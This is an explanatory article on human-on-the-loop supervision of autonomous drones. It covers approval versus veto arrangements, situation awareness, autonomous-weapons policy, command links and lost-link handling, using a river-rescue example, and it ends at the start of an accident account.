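# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous drones

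## What an operator supervises when a drone flies itself

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a drone plans and flies its own mission while a person, the operator, watches and steps in when something needs correcting. The operator neither steers the aircraft nor approves each action. Much of the interest in this approach comes from wanting to use fewer people. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) pointed out that the Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each needed a crew of two, and that the armed forces wanted one person to supervise several aircraft instead. Rescue services have a related motive, because several drones can search a river faster than one, but few crews could spare a pilot for each.

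### The parts of the system

DroneResponse, a research system for emergency missions, is one example of what an operator supervises. A group at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana has been developing it with firefighters from nearby South Bend. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes its recent form. Each aircraft carries an autopilot, also called a flight controller, which keeps it stable and moves it to a commanded position. A second, more powerful onboard computer runs the mission software and the image recognition that looks for people and objects in the camera's pictures. A mesh radio, in which every aircraft can relay messages for the others, links the drones to each other and to the ground. The ground control station holds the operator's screens and shared services for monitoring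 and mission planning. The group has flown its hardware on two types of aircraft, with endurances of 60 and 40 minutes, so drones routinely return home to save their batteries during a long search.

If the radio link fails, the aircraft keeps flying because the autopilot and mission software are on board, but the operator can no longer see what it is doing or command it. The autopilot's default response is return to launch, an automatic flight back to the take-off point. It responds the same way when the battery drops below a set level (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*).

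### Three loops, and a health check across them

A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing the measurement with what is wanted, correcting, and measuring again. Whoever or whatever makes the correction closes the loop. Cummings and colleagues sort the work of operating a drone into three such loops, one inside another:

- The flight loop is innermost. It keeps the aircraft stable from moment to moment, within the limits that aerodynamics sets.
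- The navigation loop takes the aircraft along its route, gets it to places on time and keeps it out of forbidden areas.
- The mission loop is outermost. It covers the payload (the camera and whatever else the drone carries) and the choice of what to do about the things the sensors pick up.

Each control loop depends on the loops nested inside it. If a drone cannot hold its height, it cannot follow its route, and it will search the wrong water. A person flying by hand therefore has little attention left for anything else. Cummings and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who had too much to attend to or prioritized the loops wrongly.

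Health monitoring runs across all three loops. A person or an automated system must continually check that the engine, battery, radio and other components are within normal limits, and this is the first task a busy person neglects. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) had five experienced military operators each monitor five simulated drones, comparing 13 health values per drone with a paper checklist and seeing only one drone's values at a time. Checking a single drone took about five minutes. Tracing a fault to its source took 13 minutes on average, and within an hour the operators called the work exhausting. The researchers then showed all five drones on the screen together and marked each value as normal, warning or fault. The check then took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds.

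Only five people took part, and all five did both versions, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of the gain. Software can easily take over comparing numbers with limits, but tracing the source of a fault got no faster.

In DroneResponse, a 2025 design, software handles the entire flight loop and most of the navigation loop. The operator and the software share the mission loop, although Cummings and colleagues argued in 2007 that decisions at this level needed judgement and abstract reasoning that automation generally could not supply. When a drone's camera picks up a possible clue, such as a hat in the water, a large language model assesses whether it fits the missing person and proposes what to do next. A separate probability model continually estimates which of five search strategies (such as searching along trails or waterways) is most likely to succeed, and that estimate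 determines how much freedom the drone has.

Suppose the model assigns 65% to searching the region around the last known position, and no more than 12% to any other strategy. The drone may then act within the leading strategy, but it needs the operator's approval to leave it. If several strategies have nearly equal percentages, the drone may switch among them without approval but must notify the operator. The drone may also make a two-minute detour to look at a red object in a tree without approval, but a detour that would use too many resources for its likely benefit goes into a queue for the operator or the system-wide planner to consider.

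One of the group's own examples shows why such restrictions are needed. They showed a language model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. One query returned the answer that the bicycle was irrelevant, and another that it was relevant despite the colour. Cleland-Huang and colleagues had tested the design only in simulation, with many of the probabilities set by their own judgement, and were still building it into the physical drones. Their work is decent evidence that such a division of labour can be built, but much weaker evidence that these restrictions are the right ones.

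*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) lists the jobs left to fighter pilots who manage escorting drones from the cockpit: defining the objectives, setting priorities, monitoring progress, and taking the decisions that require human judgement. Although the setting is very different, the list fits a river search well enough. Three of these jobs come up occasionally, but monitoring is continuous, and an operator who has stopped monitoring will not know when a decision needs human judgement.

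### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe where the person stands in relation to an action.

With a **human in the loop**, the system waits for a person's approval before it takes a given action. If nobody responds, the action does not happen.

With a **human on the loop**, the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead.

With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts and no person can intervene. People influence what it does only beforehand, through its design and mission settings.

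The terms became common largely through military planning and the debate over autonomous weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009) described swarms of partially autonomous aircraft monitored by a single operator. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes the Air Force as expecting that "humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". The report sorted robotic weapons into the three classes by whether they can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human input. The U.S. Defense Department's 2012 directive used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for the middle class, according to Human Rights Watch's (2013) review of the policy.

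Human Rights Watch counted a weapon system as fully autonomous, even with a person on the loop, if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The same reasoning applies well beyond weapons. A supervisor with an override button also needs enough time and information to use it.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Brandon Baker, then the Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to take the man "out of the loop" and put him "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small drones, with a human still making the decisions about airstrikes. By the definitions above, his pilot would be on the loop for the flying and in the loop for the strikes. The terms are therefore more useful when applied to actions than to whole aircraft. DroneResponse's makers describe it as a human-on-the-loop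 system, yet in the 2025 design a drone waits for permission before it enters prohibited airspace. Designers have to choose which actions need the operator's approval and which the operator can only veto, and both options have drawbacks.

### Situation awareness

An operator who seldom acts can easily lose track of what is happening. Keeping track is usually called situation awareness, and the standard account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels. The first is perceiving what is happening, for instance that one drone has slowed down and descended. The second is understanding why, in this case that the drone has met mist and is flying low and slow so that its camera can still make out a person. The third is projecting what comes next, perhaps that at this speed the drone will need to return before it has finished its stretch of river. An operator with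 only the first level may order the drone back up to its old height and make the search worse.

One remedy is to show on the screen why a drone has changed its behaviour. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested this with 26 students from a course on drone software, who watched recordings of simulated missions that included these explanations. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students failed to understand or check all of them. The students were not trained operators, so the figure is only a rough guide, but they also had no other tasks to distract them. In response, the researchers showed the full explanation only when the drone's software had low confidence in its decision.

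A related hazard is attentional tunnelling, in which a person fixes on one piece of information and misses others that matter. Firefighters had told the Notre Dame group that once they found a victim, they would want to give that victim all their attention. They could then miss important information about the other drones still in flight.

### Four drones over a river

The running example is a river search adapted from a use case that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer developed with South Bend's firefighters and described in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020). A person is missing in the water, and one operator supervises four drones. Each drone can search, detect a possible victim, track that person, call a second drone to deliver a float, and return to its launch point when its battery is low. An incident commander directs the crew of a rescue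 boat that is standing by, but only the operator commands the drones.

Before take-off, the firefighters mark the stretch of river to search, and the operator sets the permissions. These determine, for example, whether a drone can start tracking by itself once its image recognition reaches a certain confidence level or must wait for confirmation. In the example, it can start by itself. The operator can change a permission at any time during the mission, such as when bad weather makes the image recognition less reliable.

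The four drones take off and fly their search patterns, and the operator helps mainly by knowing the river. People in the water tend to get caught among tree roots on the outer banks and in strainers, obstructions that let water through but trap a body. The operator can mark such places for the drones to search first, or to pass over lower and slower for a sharper picture.

When Drone 1 detects what may be a person, it raises an alert and begins tracking, and the operator looks at the pictures. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it and send the drone back to searching, or ask for more pictures from other heights and angles if a branch is in the way. If Drone 2 reports a person at nearly the same place, the two drones have to work out whether they have found one person or two. Under a canyon wall, where satellite positioning is poor, the operator may have to decide this and choose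 which drone does the tracking.

Once the sighting is confirmed, the operator tells the incident commander, who sends the boat. Drone 1's software compares how long the boat and a float would take to arrive. If the float would be quicker, the software calls Drone 2 to deliver one, and in the example the delivery goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The operator may stop it because the boat is closer than the software estimates, or because the pictures show that the person is unconscious and could not hold a float, or is already sitting safely on a rock. The operator can also order a delivery if the drones fail to arrange one.

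When Drone 1's battery runs low, a warning appears on the operator's screen, and the drones select a replacement to take over the tracking before Drone 1 returns to launch. The operator may name a different replacement, or may forbid the return if losing sight of the victim would be worse than losing the aircraft. Discussions with the US Navy about sailors overboard produced a similar idea, a floating drone that would stay with the victim until its battery died, then land on the water and serve as a beacon.

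Once the tracking is secure, the operator checks that the drone over the victim has enough battery to stay there and recalls the drones no longer needed. After the boat crew reaches the victim, the operator brings the last drone home.

Later calculations assume that each drone in the example needs the operator's attention once every 240 seconds on average, and that each call for attention takes 40 seconds to handle. Both numbers are illustrative, and neither comes from a DroneResponse trial. With four drones, a call arrives once a minute on average. In a real search, the calls would bunch together, because a single sighting can require the operator to check a picture, talk to the incident commander and judge a float delivery within a couple of minutes.

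## Approval or veto: how the two arrangements differ

Approval and veto arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose Drone 1 has found someone in the river and its software calls Drone 2 to deliver a float, but the operator is studying Drone 1's pictures and misses the call. If the delivery needs approval, Drone 2 keeps searching and holds the float until the operator answers. If the operator has only a veto, Drone 2 leaves at once to deliver it.

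Researchers commonly place such systems on a ten-level scale of automation devised by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank and reproduced in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005). At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and carries it out if they don't. Experimenters call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". At level 7, the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. The border between levels 6 and 7 is not entirely firm, because a veto period too short for anyone to use leaves the operator unable to stop the action, as at level 7.

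Operators may be silent because they agree with the drone or because they are busy with another one, and the software can rarely tell which. The radio link may also have failed. In that case, a drone that needs approval receives no answer and holds back, whereas a drone subject to veto would go on acting, and the operator could neither learn of the action nor stop it. To keep the veto effective, a designer therefore has to add a condition, such as allowing the drone to start a new action only after the ground station has confirmed that the notice arrived. Even then, the operator may not have read the notice.

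### Which errors silence produces

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish errors of commission (taking a wrong action) from errors of omission (failing to act). When the supervisor does not respond, approval leads to errors of omission, such as a float that never leaves, while veto leads to errors of commission, such as a drone that abandons its stretch of river to bring a float to a log.

Suppose a drone proposes 100 actions, 95 of them right and 5 wrong, and its operator overlooks one proposal in five but judges the rest perfectly. Under approval, the overlooked proposals lapse, so 19 right actions never happen. Under veto, the overlooked proposals go ahead, so one wrong action happens. If the operator overlooked two in five, the numbers would be 38 and 2. Inattention increases both kinds of error, but the ratio between them stays at 19 to 1, the same as the ratio of right proposals to wrong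 ones.

On these illustrative numbers, approval is better only if a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as a missed right one. If the software is right only four times in five, the threshold drops to 4. A veto therefore makes more sense as the software gets more accurate, and less sense when mistakes can't be undone. A veto looks reasonable for the float, because a wasted delivery would take some minutes from the search and perhaps lose a float, whereas a missed delivery could lead to a death.

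This arithmetic is weak because it assumes that an operator who looks will judge correctly. After their trial with students, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang ran a larger study with 78 online crowd workers and seven people with drone experience. The participants watched recordings of simulated four-drone missions, each about 90 seconds long, then answered questions about what had happened. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed that a person was there. The crowd workers who saw that recording judged only 23% of the mission's state correctly, compared with 62.5% for those who saw a drone respond correctly to mist.

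Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explaining a drone's decision on the screen makes people more inclined to accept it, whether or not the decision is correct. Their study supports this only in part. Every recording came with an explanation of some kind, so nobody knows how the participants would have done without one, and telling a person from an object in a video may be harder than recognizing mist. The participants also had no button to press. Still, if people with drone experience accept a false sighting when their only job is to watch, some operators will approve one when prompted. Requiring approval protects against inattention, since nothing happens until someone responds, but it protects much less against misplaced trust.

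### What the operator needs to see

A request for approval concerns one decision, so the screen can show all the relevant information together. In the design by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the drone delays the action and the operator sees images and locations of the clue, the proposed plan with its reasons, and an estimate of the resources the plan would use.

An operator with a veto needs a wider view, because any of the four drones may be about to do something and the operator can only veto a planned action they have seen. During flight, the same design displays each drone's assignment, marks the drones that have changed their own behaviour, and raises alerts about high uncertainty or conflicts with policy. The operator can open the reasons behind any decision. The operator also needs to know how much time remains before an action can no longer be stopped, which is not among the features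 above.

More information on the screen does not necessarily help. Two of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings showed two drones reacting to events at the same time. With short labels next to the drones, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Each crowd worker saw only one of the five recordings, so each recording had roughly 16 viewers and the gap amounts to two or three people. Only about 20% of those who watched these two recordings reported looking at the video from both drones. This is more worrying for a veto arrangement, because the rest had checked at most one of the two claims on their screen, and one of the two was false.

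### The time budget

A veto takes several steps, and each of them uses up part of the veto window. Suppose the operator needs 5 seconds to notice that Drone 2 intends to leave, 10 seconds to understand why, and 3 seconds to decide. Suppose also that the stop command needs 2 seconds to cross the radio link and take effect on the aircraft. All these figures are illustrative. They add up to

5 + 10 + 3 + 2 = 20 seconds.

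A 10-second veto window is too short for this operator, who will have seen the notice but be only halfway through understanding it when the window closes. A better alert might cut the time taken to notice it to 1 second, but the operator would still need 16 seconds in total. The operator can meet the deadline only by vetoing without understanding the notice, which takes exactly 10 seconds.

A 20-second window would also be too short, because 20 seconds is only a typical response time. If half of the operator's responses take longer, half of the vetoes come too late. The designer has to plan for slow responses, including when the operator is already dealing with another drone. In the river example, a call takes 40 seconds to handle, so an operator who has just begun one when the notice appears may need a minute to respond.

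Approval involves much the same steps as a veto, but they delay the action. Every approved action starts about 20 seconds late, because the operator has to notice the request, understand it and decide, and the answer has to reach the drone. If the operator is away, the action does not start at all. A 20-second delay matters a good deal when someone is drowning, but hardly at all when the drone is making a detour to look at a piece of clothing.

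For some actions, a designer can avoid much of this delay. Suppose the flight with the float takes 90 seconds. If Drone 2 needs approval before it leaves, the float arrives after about 110 seconds. If Drone 2 leaves at once and the operator can call it back at any point before the drop, the float arrives after 90 seconds, and the operator can veto the delivery during the flight with 70 seconds to spare. The designer could also let the drone leave freely but require approval for the drop, which can't be undone. This adds no delay if the operator answers during the flight, but otherwise the drone hovers with its float above a person who needs it. For that reason, the whole delivery in the river example is under a veto.

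Designers can also give the operator more time to intervene by showing a plan while the software is still working it out. In the simulation by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, a language model handled each clue in a series of stages that took 30 to 45 seconds each. Five of those stages were spent reasoning about the clue, from its relevance to whether a person should take part in the decision, and together they took between two and a half and nearly four minutes. Results appeared on the screen after each stage, so an attentive operator could see a change of plan coming well before any drone turned. Much of that warning time existed only because the model was slow, and a faster model would shorten it unless the designers kept a pause.

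### What the experiments with simulated drones found

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two arrangements, with manual control as a third condition. Participants handled one, two or four simulated drones, and the researchers also varied how reliable the software's advice was. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness of the three, although participants did not always rate their workload as lower. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones grew.

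One plausible reason for the advantage of consent is that operators who must approve a proposal have to look at it, whereas under management by exception they can let it pass unread. If so, requiring approval keeps operators informed about the mission as well as blocking bad actions, but it also interrupts them regularly.

Later experiments did not repeat the result. Ruff and other colleagues compared consent with exception again, using two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Participants under management by exception saw a notice of what the software was about to do, and often did it themselves before the time ran out. In a follow-up with four drones, the researchers varied the time allowed for an override. The two arrangements still performed equally well, but shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance.

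Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these participants either did not evaluate the computer's recommendations properly or did not trust them. Participants who distrusted the recommendations may have been checking each one before acting on it, in which case they were in effect giving approval under a deadline. Anyone who clicked only to dismiss the countdown was not supervising the system. The logs of both groups would look the same, but researchers could tell them apart by planting some wrong recommendations among the right ones, because only people who check would refuse the wrong ones.

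Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan also ran an experiment in which each participant supervised four simulated armed drones. Each of the four levels of automated help, the highest of which was management by exception, had only three participants. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, every participant completed two 30-minute sessions with 19 targets to destroy, one session with few changes of plan and one with many. At each target, a drone had 10 seconds to arm its weapon and another 20 to fire.

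Management by exception did best on several measures, including how little time drones spent waiting for the operator. The researchers describe its advantage in waiting time as significant against all three other levels, but only the comparison with the manual level meets their threshold of p = 0.05 (the other two p-values were 0.053 and 0.078). In the session with many changes of plan, management by exception also produced higher scores than one of the other levels, but not significantly higher than the other two.

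However, it also led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target by mistake. Both results are to be expected, because a drone that does not wait for an answer loses no time but hits the wrong target when its orders have changed and the operator has not caught up. With three people per level, one inattentive participant could account for much of the difference, so the experiment is a weak basis for estimating how often such mistakes would happen.

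Participants performed worst at the level where the software predicted when they would be overloaded and showed the predictions on a timeline. They became overwhelmed trying to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once, when they would have done better to deal with the next few minutes. A veto screen also has to show what the drones are going to do, so it probably works better if it shows the next action the operator can still stop and leaves the rest of the plan in the background.

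Participants with a veto still had to keep up with events. Across the experiment, most of the waiting occurred because a participant had not realized that a drone needed attention.

### Permissions that change during flight

A designer can use both arrangements in the same mission. In Agrawal and colleagues' model for DroneResponse, each permission covers one kind of decision, so tracking a possible victim, choosing a replacement drone and returning to launch can each have their own setting. If the operator withdraws the tracking permission mid-flight, tracking switches from veto to approval and the other settings don't change.

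The change can be partial. Agrawal and colleagues suggest raising the confidence that the image recognition must reach before a drone may start tracking by itself. The operator might require 80% in clear weather and 95% in mist (both figures are illustrative). The drone would then act alone on obvious sightings and refer doubtful ones to the operator. Similarly, an operator who does not trust a drone to pick its own height and speed can narrow the range it may choose from.

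Changing a permission is one of three ways to intervene in this model. The operator can also supply information, such as a corrected arrival time for the rescue boat, and let the drones decide how to respond, or can issue a direct command. For example, if Drone 1's battery is running low and its software has begun to look for a replacement, the operator can assign the tracking to Drone 2. This command also suspends Drone 1's search, so it vetoes one decision and supplies another in a single step. It applies only to the case at hand, and the drones will again choose for themselves the next time a battery runs low. Changing a permission would affect every later case in which the operator gives no instruction.

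An operator who frequently changes the drones' permissions has to remember the current settings. Four drones with five permissions each have 20 settings, and an operator who forgets that tracking now needs approval may assume from a quiet screen that a drone is tracking when it is waiting for approval. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent changes in autonomy lowered operators' situation awareness and forced them to keep reassessing what the machines would do. They built their own model from five use cases, most of which came from their group's work with firefighters and other partners, and had not yet tested it with real drones. The model is useful for listing the choices a designer has to make, but it cannot show how many changes an operator can keep track of.

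Cleland-Huang and colleagues largely let the software decide whether to ask or act, in an arrangement they call dual-phase human oversight. Before an action, the drone consults the operator and waits for an answer if the action is uncertain, costly or ethically difficult. Once the drones are carrying out their tasks, the operator supervises them on the loop and can step in at any time. In one simulated mission, seven drones were looking for a lost girl near a mountain lake and had started by searching the area where she was last seen. A drone then found a red hat by the shore that matched her clothing. This made a search of the water much more plausible, but not enough for the drones to change strategy by themselves, so the operator received an alert and confirmed the change. One drone went to the lakeshore, three began to sweep the lake, and one of the drones soon found the girl playing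 near the water.

Part of the decision to ask depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and greatest when all options are equally likely. In the example where the model gives one search strategy 65%, entropy is about 1.6 bits. In the other example, four strategies have between 21% and 23% each and a fifth has 12%, so entropy is about 2.3 bits, close to the maximum for five options. When entropy is low, a drone must stay with the leading strategy, but when it is high, the drone only has to notify the operator of a switch, unless it is switching to the fifth strategy, which still requires permission.

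Under this rule, the drone has the most freedom when the model knows least about where the person is. This makes some sense, because leaving a strategy rated at 65% goes against the available evidence, while switching from one at 23% to one at 22% goes against almost none. But the rule suits an operator who is short of time better than one who knows the river well. An experienced river rescuer might be most useful when the model is undecided, but at that point the rescuer receives a notice that doesn't ask for a response.

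Other requests go first to three software advisers, each a language model with its own standards for safety, ethics or regulation. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of a plan to cross protected airspace to look for a capsized boat. The regulatory adviser might object, the ethical adviser might consider the violation justified because lives are at stake, and the safety adviser might point to hazards along the route. If the three cannot agree, the operator decides.

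Any such mixed design depends on first sorting the actions correctly. A further language-model stage uses the plan, the advisers' concerns and the probability model to determine whether a person should take part in a decision. If the software wrongly classes a high-stakes action as low-stakes, the operator receives no approval request and has to catch the action under the veto arrangement, with no special warning. As a remedy, the designers set hard limits, for instance on height and battery reserve, that hold regardless of the language model's output. Those limits keep the aircraft from doing something physically dangerous, but it could still search the wrong valley.

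### Weapons

The same choice carries much higher stakes with weapons and often leaves much less time. Mitchell and colleagues describe an officer who coordinates a warship's air defence, identifies unknown aircraft, warns them off and, if necessary, orders a launch. If too many tasks arrive at once, the officer may give orders too late, and an enemy aircraft may sink the ship. An overloaded officer may also fail to call off a weapon that is heading for an airliner.

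The military case for a veto rests on the first danger. An attack may be over before anyone has finished approving a response, and several missiles may arrive together. By the illustrative budget above, approval takes 20 seconds, during which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 6 kilometres. An enemy who can jam the radio link can also stop every weapon that needs approval to fire. Supporters of a veto can point out that a missed interception kills people just as a mistaken one does. During such an attack, an operator's silence can therefore lead to deaths under either arrangement.

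The case for approval rests on the second danger, and the US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the best-known example. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Mitchell and colleagues note that crews often run the Patriot in highly automated modes that correspond to level 6, and they consider it particularly prone to errors of commission. At that level the system would have fired if a crew had stayed silent, but this does not establish that either crew did. A crew that believes a false identification may approve firing as readily as it would let a veto countdown run out, much as the experienced participants in the drone study accepted a false detection of a person.

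The choice between approval and veto also depends on the ratio of right proposals to wrong ones. Most of the targets that the software proposes will be real when enemy missiles are common and friendly aircraft keep away, but even a small rate of misidentification can make a large share of the proposals wrong when the sky is full of friendly aircraft and enemy ones are rare. The same weapon and software may therefore call for a veto arrangement on one day and approval on another. The better choice may also differ by type of target, since a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide and has nobody on board, while an aircraft usually leaves somewhat more time and may carry a friendly crew.

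Approval is also limited by the number of targets an operator can assess. If understanding a target takes 10 seconds and deciding takes 3, one person can properly consider four targets a minute. If the software proposes ten, the operator must either leave the other six unanswered or approve them without thought. The record will show a human decision for every strike, but in practice the operator will only have delayed an automatic process by a second or two. A veto with a long window might have given more protection.

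The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 revision kept this wording from the original directive of November 2012. The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, semi-autonomous weapons roughly match the human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons come closest to the human on the loop. The requirement for human judgement therefore applies to both arrangements without requiring either one. The directive does not cover drones that are not weapons, such as those over the river.

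Supporters and critics both point to this flexibility. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. The wording is meant to be flexible because the department expects some attacks to leave no time for approval. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) argues that the revision missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text. It also objects that the directive allows sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control of the weapons. If a weapon has both an approval mode and a veto mode, the buyer could then choose between them.

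Congress may turn the phrase into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee completed a draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself, but neither phrase sets a minimum time for an operator to look at a target.

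Testing could measure how well a crew's veto works. The Department of Defense requires weapons to demonstrate their performance and reliability under realistic conditions. For a supervised weapon, testers could present the crew with friendly aircraft that the software has misidentified, at the pace of a real attack, and count how many the crew saves. If the crew saves almost none, the veto is not usable, even if the weapon's mode is called supervised.

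## Positive control: whether the drone does what it is told, in time

A veto is useful only if the drone stops when the operator tells it to. This depends on what engineers call positive control. ASTM's *Design of the Command and Control System for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (F3002-22), a voluntary industry standard from 2022, defines it as the condition in which commanded changes in the flight path produce the expected manoeuvre within an expected time. The standard applies mainly to drones of up to 25 kilograms.

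A drone can fail to meet this definition in two ways. If the operator orders Drone 2 to stop, it might do the wrong thing, such as speeding up, or it might stop too late, such as half a minute later, after dropping its float. Somebody has to decide beforehand how quickly the drone should respond. Otherwise neither the operator nor the software can distinguish a slow response from a failed one.

In military use, positive control can instead mean that nothing happens without explicit authorization, as in the approval arrangement. During the Cold War, American bomber crews who took off on a warning would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a coded order to continue.

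A system can have either kind of control without the other. A bomber with a broken radio would still turn back, so it would not attack without authorization, but its headquarters could no longer direct it. Over the river, Drone 2 leaves with its float without authorization, so it lacks positive control in the military sense, but it may still stop within two seconds of a command. An operator with a veto relies entirely on control in ASTM's sense, because the drone has already begun to act.

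### One "hold position" command

Suppose Drone 2 is carrying its float upstream at 6 metres per second when the operator sees that the person is sitting safely on a rock. The operator presses "hold position", which should make the drone brake and hover. The command can fail at any point between the button press and the hover.

A stop command may fail at the operator's controls. If the screen has frozen, the command isn't sent, and the operator can tell only if the ground station normally marks each command as sent. Selecting the wrong drone is worse, because every later step works correctly. If the operator means to stop Drone 2 but selects Drone 3, Drone 3 stops and reports that it has stopped, while Drone 2 flies on. The operator will notice only if the confirmation names the drone prominently.

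Next, software checks that the command is complete, that this operator may command this drone, and perhaps that the manoeuvre is safe. It may wrongly refuse a sensible command, so the operator needs to see the refusal and the reason for it. Otherwise the operator can't tell a refusal from a failed radio.

The command then travels over the uplink, the radio path from the ground to the aircraft, and may get lost or arrive damaged. Receivers check each message for errors and discard the bad ones, but they miss a few. ASTM allows undetected errors in at most 0.001% of transactions. If each of the four drones exchanged ten messages a second with the ground (an illustrative rate), the limit would permit one or two undetected errors among the 144,000 messages sent each hour. Most would do no harm, but a designer might still want a second message to confirm an irreversible action, such as dropping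 the float.

The ground station normally waits for an acknowledgement. If none comes, it can't determine whether the command or the reply was lost, so it sends the command again. Repeating "hold position" is harmless, but repeating "move five metres left" could move the drone ten metres unless each command carries a number that lets the drone detect repeats.

The autopilot may reject the command when it arrives, for example because it has lost satellite positioning and has no reliable position to hold. Acceptance means only that the autopilot will attempt the manoeuvre, so the operator's screen should not present it as success.

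The drone then has to brake. Suppose half a second has passed since the operator pressed the button, and the drone slows by 4 metres per second every second. It covers 3 metres before it begins to brake and then needs

6² / (2 × 4) = 4.5 metres

and 1.5 seconds to stop. The whole response takes 2 seconds, the figure used in the earlier time budget for a veto, and 7.5 metres. At 12 metres per second, the same drone would need 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. An expected time of 2 seconds would therefore produce a false report of failure whenever the drone was flying fast, so the software should calculate it from the current speed. Strong wind or a failing motor can lengthen the stop further.

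Finally, the drone's telemetry, the data it sends back, has to show that its speed has dropped to zero. If telemetry arrives once a second, the operator may have to wait about 3 seconds after pressing the button before concluding that Drone 2 has not obeyed. A good display would distinguish "sent", "accepted" and "holding", since only "holding" confirms that the operator had positive control.

### Heartbeats, timeouts and old data

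An operator on the loop may send no commands for many minutes, and the link could fail during that time without anyone noticing. The ground station and the drone therefore exchange short, regular messages called heartbeats, often once a second, to show that the link works. When several in a row fail to arrive, the software treats the link as lost.

The designer has to choose how many missed heartbeats in a row count as a lost link. Suppose each heartbeat has a 10% chance of going missing, independently of the others. If the software waited for three misses, it would wrongly declare a lost link about three times an hour for one drone, or 13 times an hour for four. If it waited for five, it would do so about once in eight hours across all four drones. But a drone flying at 12 metres per second would then cover 60 metres before the software reacted to a real failure, instead of 36. In practice,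 missed heartbeats also come in clusters, for instance when a drone passes behind a canyon wall, so false declarations would be more common than this calculation suggests.

ASTM defines lost link as the loss of positive control of the drone because a necessary control or monitoring link has degraded, failed or been interrupted. The link must report its status to the onboard flight control system, and the national aviation authority sets the longest interruption allowed before the drone enters the lost-link condition. The link timeout is the further delay between confirming the loss and starting the lost-link procedure. If confirmation takes 5 seconds and the timeout is 10 seconds, a drone flying at 12 metres per second travels another 180 metres on its old plan before it starts a procedure such as returning to launch. A longer timeout avoids abandoning a search over a brief interruption,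 but leaves the drone outside anyone's control for longer.

A link can also fail in one direction only. If only the uplink fails, the operator still sees the drone moving normally on the map, but no commands reach the drone. To reveal this, the drone can include in each heartbeat it sends the number of the last heartbeat it received from the ground. If that number stops rising, the operator knows the drone can no longer receive commands. Where a manufacturer needs the downlink for safety, ASTM also requires the ground station to be able to monitor the uplink's bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. A rising rate can give some warning before the link fails.

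If the downlink fails, the map keeps showing the drone's last known position. After 10 seconds, a drone flying at 12 metres per second could be 120 metres from its symbol. This is especially misleading after a "hold position" command, because the symbol would also stay still if the drone had obeyed. The display therefore needs to show how old each position is, for example by greying out the symbol and drawing a growing circle around it to mark where the drone could be.

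### The Airspeeder accident at Goodwood

In July 2019 the crew of an Australian company lost control of the Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram electric quadcopter, during a demonstration for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) that a pilot flew the aircraft with a hand-held transmitter and that its only automatic function was to level itself. It had no satellite positioning, so it could not fly itself back to its launch point or keep within a geofence, a software boundary that a drone may not cross.

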